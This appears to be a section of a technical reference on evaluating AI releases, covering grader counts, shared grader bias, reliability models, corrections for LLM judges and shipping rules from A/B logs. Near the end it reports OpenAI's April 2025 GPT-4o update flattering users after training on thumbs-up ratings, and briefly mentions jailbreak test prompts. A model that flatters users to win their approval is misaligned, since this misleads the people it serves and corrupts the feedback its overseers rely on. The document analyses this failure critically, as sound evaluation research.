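Suppose each attempt at a task costs an AI agent $20 in computing and setup, each grade costs $5, and the variance among grades of the same attempt is 2.25 times the variance in true quality between attempts. *K*\* is then 3. A budget of $2,100 pays for 84 attempts with one grader each or 60 attempts with three, and using three graders gives about 25% less variance. For a chat reply that costs a cent to generate, the formula gives 0.07, so one grader is enough.

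A team can also run out of useful outputs to grade. If two versions of a model give different answers to only 100 requests, a team with 300 queries can have three people compare each pair of answers. Once every pair has been compared once, further queries can reduce only the error that comes from the graders.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a related result for choosing the better of two yes-or-no classifiers. With a large enough budget, the team is most likely to choose correctly if it collects one label per item instead of taking a majority vote on fewer items. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that this holds for every budget, and a search of more than four billion parameter settings found no exception.

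Three graders who are each wrong 25% of the time produce a majority that is wrong only 15.6% of the time. This makes the expected gap between the classifiers on each item 1.375 times as large. But grading three times as many items once each reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which helps more. This is true at any error rate below 50%, because a majority of three always widens the gap by less than 1.5 times.

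Suppose the challenger's answer is truly better on 60% of the requests where the versions differ, and a team picks the version that wins more comparisons. With such graders, the team chooses the challenger about 96% of the time if it collects one grade on each of 300 requests, and about 92% if it collects three grades on each of 100.

Dorner and Hardt identify three exceptions to their rule: when unlabeled items are expensive, when label errors systematically favor the worse classifier, and when majority voting improves labels mainly where more accurate labels help the better classifier. The rule also applies only when the team cares about the overall comparison rather than any single item.

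Repeating a query makes sense when one output could decide the release. Suppose a single dangerous answer would stop the release, 1 output in 100 is dangerous, and graders flag 90% of dangerous answers and 2% of safe ones. After one flag, there is a 31% chance that the answer is dangerous. That chance would rise to 95% if a second grader also flagged the answer, and fall to 4% if the second grader didn't. The second grade is probably worth more than a first grade on another random output.

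### Why some studies recommend dozens of graders

Other researchers give the opposite advice, based on simulations of noisy graders. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that separating two models by mean absolute error took at least 25 raters, even with 1,000 items. In *Forest vs Tree* (2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten grades per item.

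The most realistic of these simulations accounts for the habits of individual graders. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used DICES, a set of 350 conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety. They drew random samples of these ratings to represent the human graders and a model that matches them perfectly. To create a worse model, they randomly changed 30% of the ratings. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal the difference.

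With mean absolute error as the measure, 1,000 ratings were enough. When the researchers sampled graders separately for each conversation, the best way to divide the ratings was 40 graders for each of 25 conversations. When they kept the same graders across conversations, as in real grading, the best division was 100 graders for each of 10 conversations, which was the largest number of graders per conversation they tried.

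This doesn't contradict the formula above, because mean absolute error is not a simple average of grades. It measures how closely a model matches the spread of human opinion on each item. Suppose 70% of people call a conversation unsafe. Model A calls it unsafe 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time. With one human grade and one response from each model, A disagrees with the human 42% of the time and B 50%, a difference of 8 points. With very many grades and responses, A's error falls to zero and B's to 20 points. Extra graders therefore make the difference easier to see, whereas in a simple average they only reduce noise.

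Majority votes hide how much graders disagree. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that two items can have the same majority label but very different levels of disagreement. A company that wants to know whether its assistant offends a tenth of its users should measure that disagreement, which requires several grades per output.

The number of graders also matters, separately from the number of grades per output. Suppose graders differ in leniency, with a standard deviation of 10 points in the pass rates they would give. If 5 people share 300 grades, their average leniency is typically off by 4.5 points, more than the 2.5 points of ordinary sampling error. With 30 people, it is off by 1.8 points. In the version of the DICES experiment that kept graders across conversations, every selected person rated every conversation, so adding people always meant adding grades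 per conversation. A release team can instead divide the outputs among 30 people, with only one person grading each output.

For accuracy against the majority label, the best number of graders was 40 on DICES, with either way of sampling, and one on a set of social media comments rated for toxicity. But Pandita and colleagues needed five times as many ratings of those comments (2,500 instead of 500) once they accounted for the same people having rated whole batches of 20. A team that ignores how each grader's habits affect a whole batch will be too confident in its result, whichever plan it uses.

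When one person compares both versions' answers, their general leniency cancels out, but a preference for something that differs between the versions, such as answer length, still biases the comparison.

### Biases that graders share

If a whole pool of graders favors one version, collecting more grades from them can make the decision worse. The regret formula that Zhang and colleagues give for a biased choice of requests applies equally to biased graders. In the earlier case, the challenger is truly better by 0.02, but the bias favors the incumbent by 0.03. Suppose each comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5.

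| Grades | Chance of the wrong choice, unbiased graders | Chance of the wrong choice, biased graders | Expected regret, biased graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 58% | 1.2 points |
| 400 | 21% | 66% | 1.3 points |
| 2,500 | 2% | 84% | 1.7 points |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 98% | 2.0 points |

The team would do better tossing a coin, which has an expected regret of 1 point, than relying on these graders. A bias of 0.01 against the challenger would be less harmful because the better version would still appear to lead, but the team would need four times as many grades to be equally sure that it leads.

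A team rarely knows the size or direction of the bias, but it can account for that uncertainty by adding the variance of the possible bias to the sampling variance. If the bias could easily be 3 points either way, 300 grades from one pool give a total standard error of 4.2 points, and 600 give 3.6. Splitting the original 300 between two pools with equally large but unrelated biases also gives 3.6. Hiring from a second pool would therefore help about as much as doubling the number of grades, though it would help less if the pools share some biases.

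LLM judges have biases of their own, including a large one from the order of the answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had three judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order reversed their preferences on 45%, 25% and 24% of pairs. A team can largely cancel this bias by running the judge in both orders, which costs little. It can also randomize the order for human graders at no cost.

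### Experts and crowdworkers with opposite winners

*Whose Gold?* mainly examines whether it matters which people a team hires as graders. Jha used MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each graded by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On 2,885 of these comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second dataset, a benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

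The experts also disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons in MultiPref. Keeping only unanimous pairs let Jha avoid choosing a rule for ties but probably selected easier comparisons. Over the whole dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha treated split pairs.

Yet both pools ranked the six models in the same order in both datasets. When some reversals favor a model and others count against it, they largely cancel in its average score. Each model's win rate still shifted by between −2.1 and +2.8 points when Jha switched pools. Some of this shift is probably due to chance, because two groups of people from the same pool would also give slightly different win rates.

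Two neighboring models swap places in the ranking only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between them. The difference between two shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so models about 4.3 points apart would have a 5% chance of swapping, and models 2 points apart would have a 22% chance. The closest pair in Jha's ranking was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping, but didn't. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position 28% of the time. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, this would happen 86% of the time.

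A team choosing one model can ignore swaps lower down the ranking. If the leader is 10 points ahead, the cheaper pool will almost certainly pick the same winner. If the lead is only 2 points, the team should have a second pool grade some of the outputs before it buys more grades from the first. The pools disagreed about as often on models of very different quality as on models of similar quality, so limiting comparisons to models that are far apart wouldn't avoid the disagreement.

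The choice of grader pool also affects which outputs look worth grading. All three of Jha's LLM judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A team that sends experts only the outputs its judge is unsure about will therefore tend to miss cases where the experts would disagree with a confident judge. Sending experts a small random sample of the confident cases would show how common such disagreements are.

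### When disagreement reflects values

Graders can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a company is building a health assistant, and 70% of doctors but only 35% of patients prefer version A, which is cautious, to version B, which is direct. If the company gives doctors' preferences weight *w* and patients' preferences weight 1 − *w*, A's score is 0.70*w* + 0.35(1 − *w*). A wins if its score is above 50%, which happens when *w* is above about 43%. More grades can make the 70% and 35% estimates more precise, but the company would still have to decide what *w* should be.

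The company has to choose how much weight to give each group before it can calculate how useful any query is. If only patients count, a doctor's grade is useful only if it helps predict patients' grades. If both groups count equally, the company can treat them as strata and allocate queries in proportion to weight times standard deviation, as in the previous section, which here gives each group about half. If the company requires that neither group find the new version worse than the old one, the most useful queries are those sent to the group whose verdict is less certain.

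In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) advise scoring a model against one grader at a time and averaging the scores, instead of scoring it against a majority vote. They recommend this when a task has no objectively correct answer, or when the harm from an error depends on whether the case is obvious or borderline. They prove that the average is an unbiased estimate of how well the model serves a randomly chosen person, if the graders are a random sample of the people it will serve.

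Taking a majority vote on each request can reverse the choice between two versions. Suppose that 75% of users prefer the challenger's answer on five of every eight requests, and everybody prefers the incumbent's on the other three. Then 47% of individual preferences favor the challenger, but panels of three would choose its answer on 53% of requests, and very large panels on 62.5%. The results differ because majority voting discards the 25% of preferences for the incumbent on the first five requests but discards none on the other three, where everybody agrees. Whether the company should deploy the challenger depends on whether it wants to satisfy as many people as possible or to give the answer most users prefer on as many requests as possible.

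For tasks with an objective answer, such as whether a tax rule applies, the team should look for the correct answer rather than rely on agreement with graders, because a model can make the same mistakes as the people grading it. Resnick and colleagues describe graders who are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier would agree with them 90% of the time, but so would a classifier that is right only 80% of the time and repeats all of their mistakes. Adding more similar graders would not help the team tell which classifier it has.

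It can be hard to tell whether graders disagree because they have different values or because some are making mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, studied this with 500 pairs of sentences. Four people decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and explained their answers. The odds of an answer that differed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for other pairs, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 35% instead of 6%. The researchers used the pattern of answers to identify the ambiguous pairs, so the method itself produces some of this difference.

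Two months later, the same people reviewed the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. Their odds of rejecting their own earlier answers were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs than on clear ones. Much of the apparent error on ambiguous pairs therefore seems to have come from people reading the sentences differently and standing by their readings.

Chew and colleagues also propose a way to test why graders disagree on other tasks. Graders review each other's answers, and a statistical model estimates how much acceptance depends on the item, the person who answered, the reviewer, and the particular pairing of the two people. If nearly all the variation comes from the items, the graders are probably trying to measure the same thing and finding some cases hard. If certain pairs consistently accept each other's answers, the graders probably belong to camps with different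 standards.

A simpler check uses only the ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin define an *opposition index* as 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings). On a scale from 0 to 4, the ratings 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and the ratings 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 have the same variance, but the first set has an index of 1 and the second has an index of 0, because only the first has people on opposite sides of the middle. Models that predicted the index from text tended to underestimate it for the most divided items.

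A team therefore can't rely on predictions to find these outputs or calculate the index from one grade per output. It could have six people from different groups grade the same 20 outputs before deciding how to use the rest of its budget. This takes 120 of its 300 queries, so it makes sense only if the team has reason to suspect that its users want different things.

### Modeling each grader's reliability

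When graders differ in skill rather than values, a team can estimate how reliable each one is and weight their grades accordingly. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It starts with a provisional grade for each output, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each grader makes each kind of error, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

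Suppose one grader is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first passes an output and the other two fail it. Starting from even odds, the first grade multiplies the odds that the output is good by 9, and each of the others multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. The odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the output is good, even though the majority failed it.

The model also estimates error rates separately for good and bad outputs. Suppose a lenient grader passes 98% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones. A fail from this grader multiplies the odds that the output is bad by 20, but a pass multiplies the odds that it is good by only 1.6. A team that needs reassurance before a release should have a stricter grader check the outputs this one passed.

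A later model, GLAD (2009), accounts for the difficulty of each output as well as the ability of each grader, so a mistake on a hard output counts less against the grader. In 2010, Raykar and colleagues learned the graders' error rates together with a classifier that predicts the correct labels.

With these estimates, a team can choose graders as well as outputs. If an expert is right 90% of the time and a crowdworker 75%, a grade from the expert provides up to 0.53 bits of information and one from the crowdworker up to 0.19. If the expert costs five times as much, five crowdworkers grading different outputs provide up to 0.94 bits for the same money. This calculation favors the crowdworkers only if their errors are independent.

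Reliability models can't detect a bias that most graders share, because they estimate each person's reliability from agreement with the others. If eight crowdworkers and two experts grade the same outputs, and the crowdworkers all pass persuasive but wrong answers, the model will rate the experts as unreliable. A few outputs with known correct grades would prevent this. The models also need several people to grade the same outputs, which uses up queries that could have covered new ones. For a single decision with 300 queries, the lost coverage may outweigh the benefit. A company that uses the same graders every month can spread the repeated grading over many decisions.

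Sometimes it is useful to compare an automatic system with a number of people. Resnick and colleagues define a system's *rater equivalence* as the smallest panel of people that predicts another person's grade at least as well as the system does. To measure it, a team sets aside one grader's answers, combines the other graders' answers into panels of one, two, three or more, and scores the panels and the system against the answers it set aside.

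Suppose panels of one, two and three people score 70, 74 and 76, and an LLM judge scores 73. The judge's rater equivalence is then 1.75, the same as using two people on three-quarters of the outputs and one person on the rest. Combining the people's answers badly would lower the panels' scores and so inflate the judge's rater equivalence. And if the judge has the same biases as the grader whose answers the team set aside, its score will be too high for any decision that depends on a different group of people.

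### Correcting a failure threshold for the judge's errors

A company with a limit on failures can use an LLM judge to check thousands of outputs, but it has to adjust the limit for the judge's mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this with two error rates: TPR, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR, the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. If the company's limit is α, a model exactly at the limit will have this share of its outputs flagged:

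- adjusted limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

Suppose the limit is a 10% failure rate, and the judge flags 85% of failures and 8% of acceptable outputs. The adjusted limit is 0.08 + 0.77 × 0.10, or 15.7%. A company that compared the judge's raw flag rate with 10% would reject models that rarely fail, because the judge would wrongly flag nearly 8% of their outputs.

The team has to estimate both error rates from outputs that people have also graded, and those estimates are uncertain. Feng and colleagues therefore lower the adjusted limit by a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors, which keeps the chance of approving a model at the limit to about 5%. The squared standard error is the sum of three parts:

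- adjusted limit × (1 − adjusted limit)/number of outputs the judge scored
- α² × TPR × (1 − TPR)/number of failures people found
- (1 − α)² × FPR × (1 − FPR)/number of acceptable outputs people found

Suppose the judge scores 5,000 outputs and people grade 300, of which 30 are failures. The margin is 2.8 points, so the judge must flag fewer than 12.9% of outputs, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate below 6.4%. Using this judge makes it harder to approve a good model, because with the 300 human grades alone, an estimated rate below 7.2% would be enough.

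Most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable outputs instead of 8%, the model would pass with an estimated failure rate below 7.8%, and the judge would be worth using. Having the judge score more outputs would help little in either case, because those scores don't make the error rates more certain. The team would need either more human grades or a better judge.

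Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers. It kept false approvals near the intended 5%, and with accurate judges it approved good models more often than a test using human grades alone. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average score directly, usually did better. A version of their test that used the judge's true error rates did best, so uncertainty about those rates made the other methods much less effective.

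That result suggests reusing old human grades to estimate the judge's error rates for each new challenger, but those rates may change with the model. If the new version writes more persuasive wrong answers, the judge will miss more of them, and the TPR estimated from the old grades will be too high. The team should have people grade at least some of the new version's outputs, including some that the judge passed. The approximations behind the safety margin also become unreliable when failures are very rare, because the team then has only a handful of failures to estimate TPR from.

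The method also treats human grades as correct. If the graders pass fluent but wrong answers, the judge's error rates will look lower than they are, and the corrected test will approve models that fail more often than the company allows.

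## What records of real launches show

Even a correct grade describes only an output, but a company releases a model for its effect on users. For example, a support assistant could start giving more accurate answers that customers find too long to read. To learn whether grades collected before a release predict its effect on users, a team has to compare grades with effects across past launches.

Schultzberg points out that agreement between an LLM judge and human graders on single outputs can't replace that comparison. A close study of one launch can't replace it either. In one constructed example, every launch raises the evaluation score and affects users only through what the score measures. But however much the score rises, the increase helps users in half of the launches and harms them in the other half. An analyst who studied any one launch would find that the score accounted for its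 whole effect on users, but still couldn't predict whether the next launch would help or harm them.

### A rule for shipping, testing or killing a change

Schultzberg's rule needs a log of past changes of the same kind, for which the team measured both the evaluation gain and the effect on users in an A/B test. For a new change with an evaluation gain of *x*, the team calculates:

- predicted effect on users = average past effect + slope × (*x* − average past gain)

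The team estimates the slope from the log and flattens it if the new evaluation is noisy. If true effects follow a bell curve around the prediction, the team can calculate the probability that the change would help users. It ships the change if that probability is at least, say, 90%, drops it if the probability is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

The paper's running example is a support agent, and the outcome is the share of tickets resolved without a hand-off to a person or further contact within seven days. Past changes raised this share by 0.05 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. They raised the evaluation score by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6, so the evaluation gains account for 60% of the variation in the effects on this share.

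If the new evaluation has a standard error of 1 point, the slope is 0.093. A gain of 4 points then gives a predicted effect of 0.38 points, with a 4% chance that the change doesn't help, so the team ships it. After a gain of 2 points that chance is 19%, so the team runs a test. The team ships a change without a test if it gains at least 2.94 points and drops it if it loses at least 3.02. Only 20% of changes meet either cut-off.

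A team that calculates this link directly from its launch log will underestimate it, because both measurements are noisy. The true evaluation gains have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so true differences account for 80% of the variance in the log. The true effects on users have a variance of 0.09, and A/B tests with a standard error of 0.3 points add another 0.09, so true differences account for only 50%. The noise therefore lowers the squared correlation from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.24. Since the team knows its standard errors, it can subtract the noise variance from each total and recover a figure close to 0.6. This correction doesn't remove the bias that arises when a judge is more accurate on one version than on the other.

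The correction also assumes that the two measurements have unrelated errors. The errors are probably related if the team scores the same sessions that the A/B test measures. In simulations where the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average estimate was 0.86 instead of 0.6.

The rule also needs many launches. When it was set to limit harmful changes to 5% of those shipped, the true rate exceeded that limit in 20% of simulated logs of 100 launches and in 6% of logs of 400. Few teams are likely to have even 100 comparable launches. They can't safely reach that number by combining different kinds of change, because data with no correlation within either of two groups can have a squared correlation of 0.81 when the groups are combined.

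### Headlines and support agents

Schultzberg tried the rule on the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments in which a media site showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. Schultzberg removed tests with faulty randomization or too few readers and kept one pair of headlines per test, which left 183 headline changes. GPT‑4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get.

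The corrected squared correlation between gains in clarity and gains in clicks was 0.023. Noise can't explain such a weak correlation, because it would have lowered the squared correlation by only about a third. The rule allowed a headline to ship untested only if its rating rose by at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

A release team that has a judge's score and a randomized trial for each past change faces the same statistical problem, but headlines are otherwise a poor model of AI releases. A reader responds to a headline with one click, whereas a new version of an assistant changes answers to many kinds of request, and its effects on users may build up over weeks. The judge also rated clarity while the site measured clicks, and a headline can win clicks by withholding the point. The analysis therefore shows that a precisely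 measured score can fail to predict an outcome, but not how well people's grades predict the results of AI releases.

Results from the digital bank Nubank are more encouraging. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares about ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Three specialists labeled conversations, and the researchers used those labels to tune LLM judges that then scored each version. For the two versions whose judged failures fell most, by 20 to 25 points, a score based on customers' willingness to recommend the service rose by about 37 points. The score barely rose for a version with almost no fall in failures.

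This is evidence that evaluation gains can predict gains for users, but the log is short and incomplete. The company used the same scores to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows how customers would have responded to them. The changes between versions were also larger than most model updates. The first version could only look up articles or transfer the customer to a person, while later ones could track and reissue cards.

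The relationship between judged failures and the recommendation score also varied between Gupta and colleagues' agents. For an agent that handles debts, judged failures fell by only 3.5 points, but the recommendation score rose by 40. For one that explains credit limits, failures on two criteria fell by 15 and 11 points, but the recommendation score rose by only 4.5. A team that used one agent's record to predict another's results could be badly wrong.

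### When a live trial is the better query

If grades predict outcomes weakly, even perfect grading does little to improve the decision. The table applies the earlier formula for decision value to the support example, where the company must either ship a change or keep the current version. It gives the expected number of extra tickets resolved per 100,000, compared with deciding immediately. The last column changes only the squared correlation, using the value from the Upworthy data.

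| Evidence before the decision | Squared correlation 0.6 | Squared correlation 0.023 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation with a standard error of 2 points | 44 | 1 |
| Evaluation with a standard error of 1 point | 60 | 2 |
| Perfect grading | 70 | 3 |
| A/B test with a standard error of 0.3 points | 62 | 62 |
| The true effect on users | 96 | 96 |

With the strong link, a fairly precise evaluation is worth about as much as the A/B test and doesn't expose anyone to a bad version. Halving its standard error from 2 points to 1 takes four times as many grades and adds 16 tickets, but further grading can add at most 10 more. With the weak link, the A/B test is worth about twenty times as much as perfect grading. A team should then spend its money on the A/B test, unless the possible harm is too severe to test on users.

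Schultzberg's rule fixes the acceptable risk in advance, whatever a test costs, so it doesn't involve this comparison. If no test were possible, a company that weighed gains and losses equally would do best to ship nearly every change that didn't lower the score, because the predicted effect would be positive.

### Auditing launches at random

A team that follows the rule stops measuring the effects of the launches it is most confident about. If developers find ways to raise the score that do nothing for customers, the largest gains become the least trustworthy, and no A/B test covers them. Schultzberg proves that anywhere from 0% to 100% of the changes shipped untested could be harmful, whatever the results of the tested changes.

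In a simulation, the link between evaluation gains and effects on users changed partway through. After that, increasing the true evaluation gain beyond 2 points made the effect on users worse. The share of shipped changes that were harmful rose to 31%, above the promised limit of 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

The remedy is to choose some approved launches at random and run an A/B test alongside each, keeping a small share of users on the old version. Random selection makes these audits representative of all the launches the team approves without a test. In the support example, audited launches should help by 0.38 points on average, and a persistent shortfall would be a reason to stop relying on the rule. When the simulated team audited 40% of approved launches, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, and the number of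 harmful launches per run fell from 59 to 23.

That team shipped about 19 changes between checks, so it had seven or eight audits each time. A company with one release a month would need to audit nearly every release to learn anything quickly. The best rate depends on what an audit costs and what it might prevent, and Schultzberg does not calculate it.

### Pricing better information by what it changes

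In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, which values information by the deployments it would change, a company must assign one model to each kind of work within a fixed budget. An exact test shows whether uncertainty about quality could still change the best assignment:

1. Find the best assignment using the current estimates.
2. Lower the score of every chosen model as far as the evidence allows, and raise every alternative as far as it allows.
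3. Find the best assignment again. If the original is still best, the decision is settled.

A chosen model that leads by 3 points is still ahead if each score is off by at most 1 point, but it could be behind if each score is off by as much as 2. The company should measure the models and kinds of work on which the two assignments differ.

The decision was rarely settled at realistic levels of uncertainty. The researchers measured how far a score can depart from the outcome a company values, using a production log of video recommendations with both clicks and likes. Groups of videos stood in for models. The gap between the click score and the rate of likes typically varied by 13 points across groups. With that much uncertainty, only 1 of 210 test assignments of language models was settled. Collecting more clicks wouldn't help, because clicks and likes measure different things.

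Removing one bias can make the choice worse. In the same log, some groups looked better partly because of which requests they had received. Perfectly correcting for this lost more likes than using the raw log (2.01 per thousand instead of 1.76), because the two biases had partly canceled.

The $35,000 mentioned at the start of this reference comes from 150 paid software management tasks. Using the best single model for every task cost $71,625. Choosing among models by their observed success rates cost $70,625, a saving of $1,000. Knowing in advance which model would succeed on each task would have cut the cost to $35,625. That further saving of $35,000 is the value of perfect information, which grades of past tasks can't fully provide.

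In a separate replay of stored model outputs, average quality rose from 0.480 to 0.526 when the company had information about true outcomes. Spending also rose, from $3,109 to $4,386 per million requests, because the company could see which expensive models were worth using. Both amounts were within the same budget.

### How OpenAI weighed its testers' concerns

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT‑4o update of April 2025 passed offline evaluations and a live trial before launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers used intelligence and safety evaluations to narrow many candidates to a handful, then ran A/B tests. Users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH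 felt off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, citing positive signals from users.

The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI knew enough before the launch to design a test for sycophancy.

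The failure was partly due to what OpenAI measured. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and relied on an A/B test that recorded reactions such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use, which flattery can improve. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a good A/B result on similar feedback was weaker evidence than it seemed. Adding users to the same test would have made the misleading result more precise. Grading conversations in which users voiced doubts, anger or risky plans would have been more likely to change the decision.

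A shipping rule based on past A/B tests wouldn't have solved this, because HH did well in its A/B test. A live trial is the better choice only if it measures what the company cares about.

OpenAI also failed in how it used the grades it had. The testers were right to be uneasy, but OpenAI gave their unease too little weight to stop the launch. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake. If no objection from testers could have stopped a launch with good metrics, their testing was of no use in deciding whether to launch.

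Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that an update with good scores has a serious fault. Testers object to 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a fault to 25%. If a faulty launch is five times as bad as a needless delay, the team should hold back any update with more than a one-in-six chance of a fault. It should therefore hold back this update after an objection, at least until people have graded outputs chosen to investigate the objection. OpenAI's account omits how often testers objected to updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this one launch how much weight such objections deserve.

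OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding. Comparing the two versions could show which flattered users more, but OpenAI also needed a minimum standard to judge whether either was acceptable.

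OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking launches over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This gives testers' judgments a way to change the decision. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, which changes the set of outputs it evaluates.

### How developers say they choose test cases

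Developers have published more about where their test cases come from than about how they divide people's grading time among those cases. In 2025, OpenAI described how internal experts spend significant time with each new model in open-ended sessions to get a feel for its behavior. These sessions can uncover faults that nobody thought to measure, but they don't give a failure rate.

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's safety tests, describe more structured test sets. OpenAI built the main safety benchmarks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from difficult production conversations, centered on cases where existing models didn't yet respond ideally. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Anthropic writes that it updated some multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with evolving threats.

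The stated criteria are difficulty, past failures and new threats, not decision value, and none of the descriptions includes an estimate of how likely a result is to change the release. Difficult cases may still have high decision value when a single severe failure would block a launch. OpenAI also made some alignment evaluations blocking before it used Astra internally, so their results could at least affect a decision directly.

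Choosing cases on which older models failed can bias a comparison with a new one, as Zouhar and colleagues warned about hard texts. Suppose two versions each fail on 10% of requests, and half of each version's failures are shared. If a team builds its test from the older version's failures, the older version fails every case and the newer one fails half, although they fail equally often overall. Similarly, OpenAI expected older models to score lower on its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. A team can avoid this bias by choosing difficult requests without looking at which version failed, or by including failures from both versions and correcting for how often it selected each kind.
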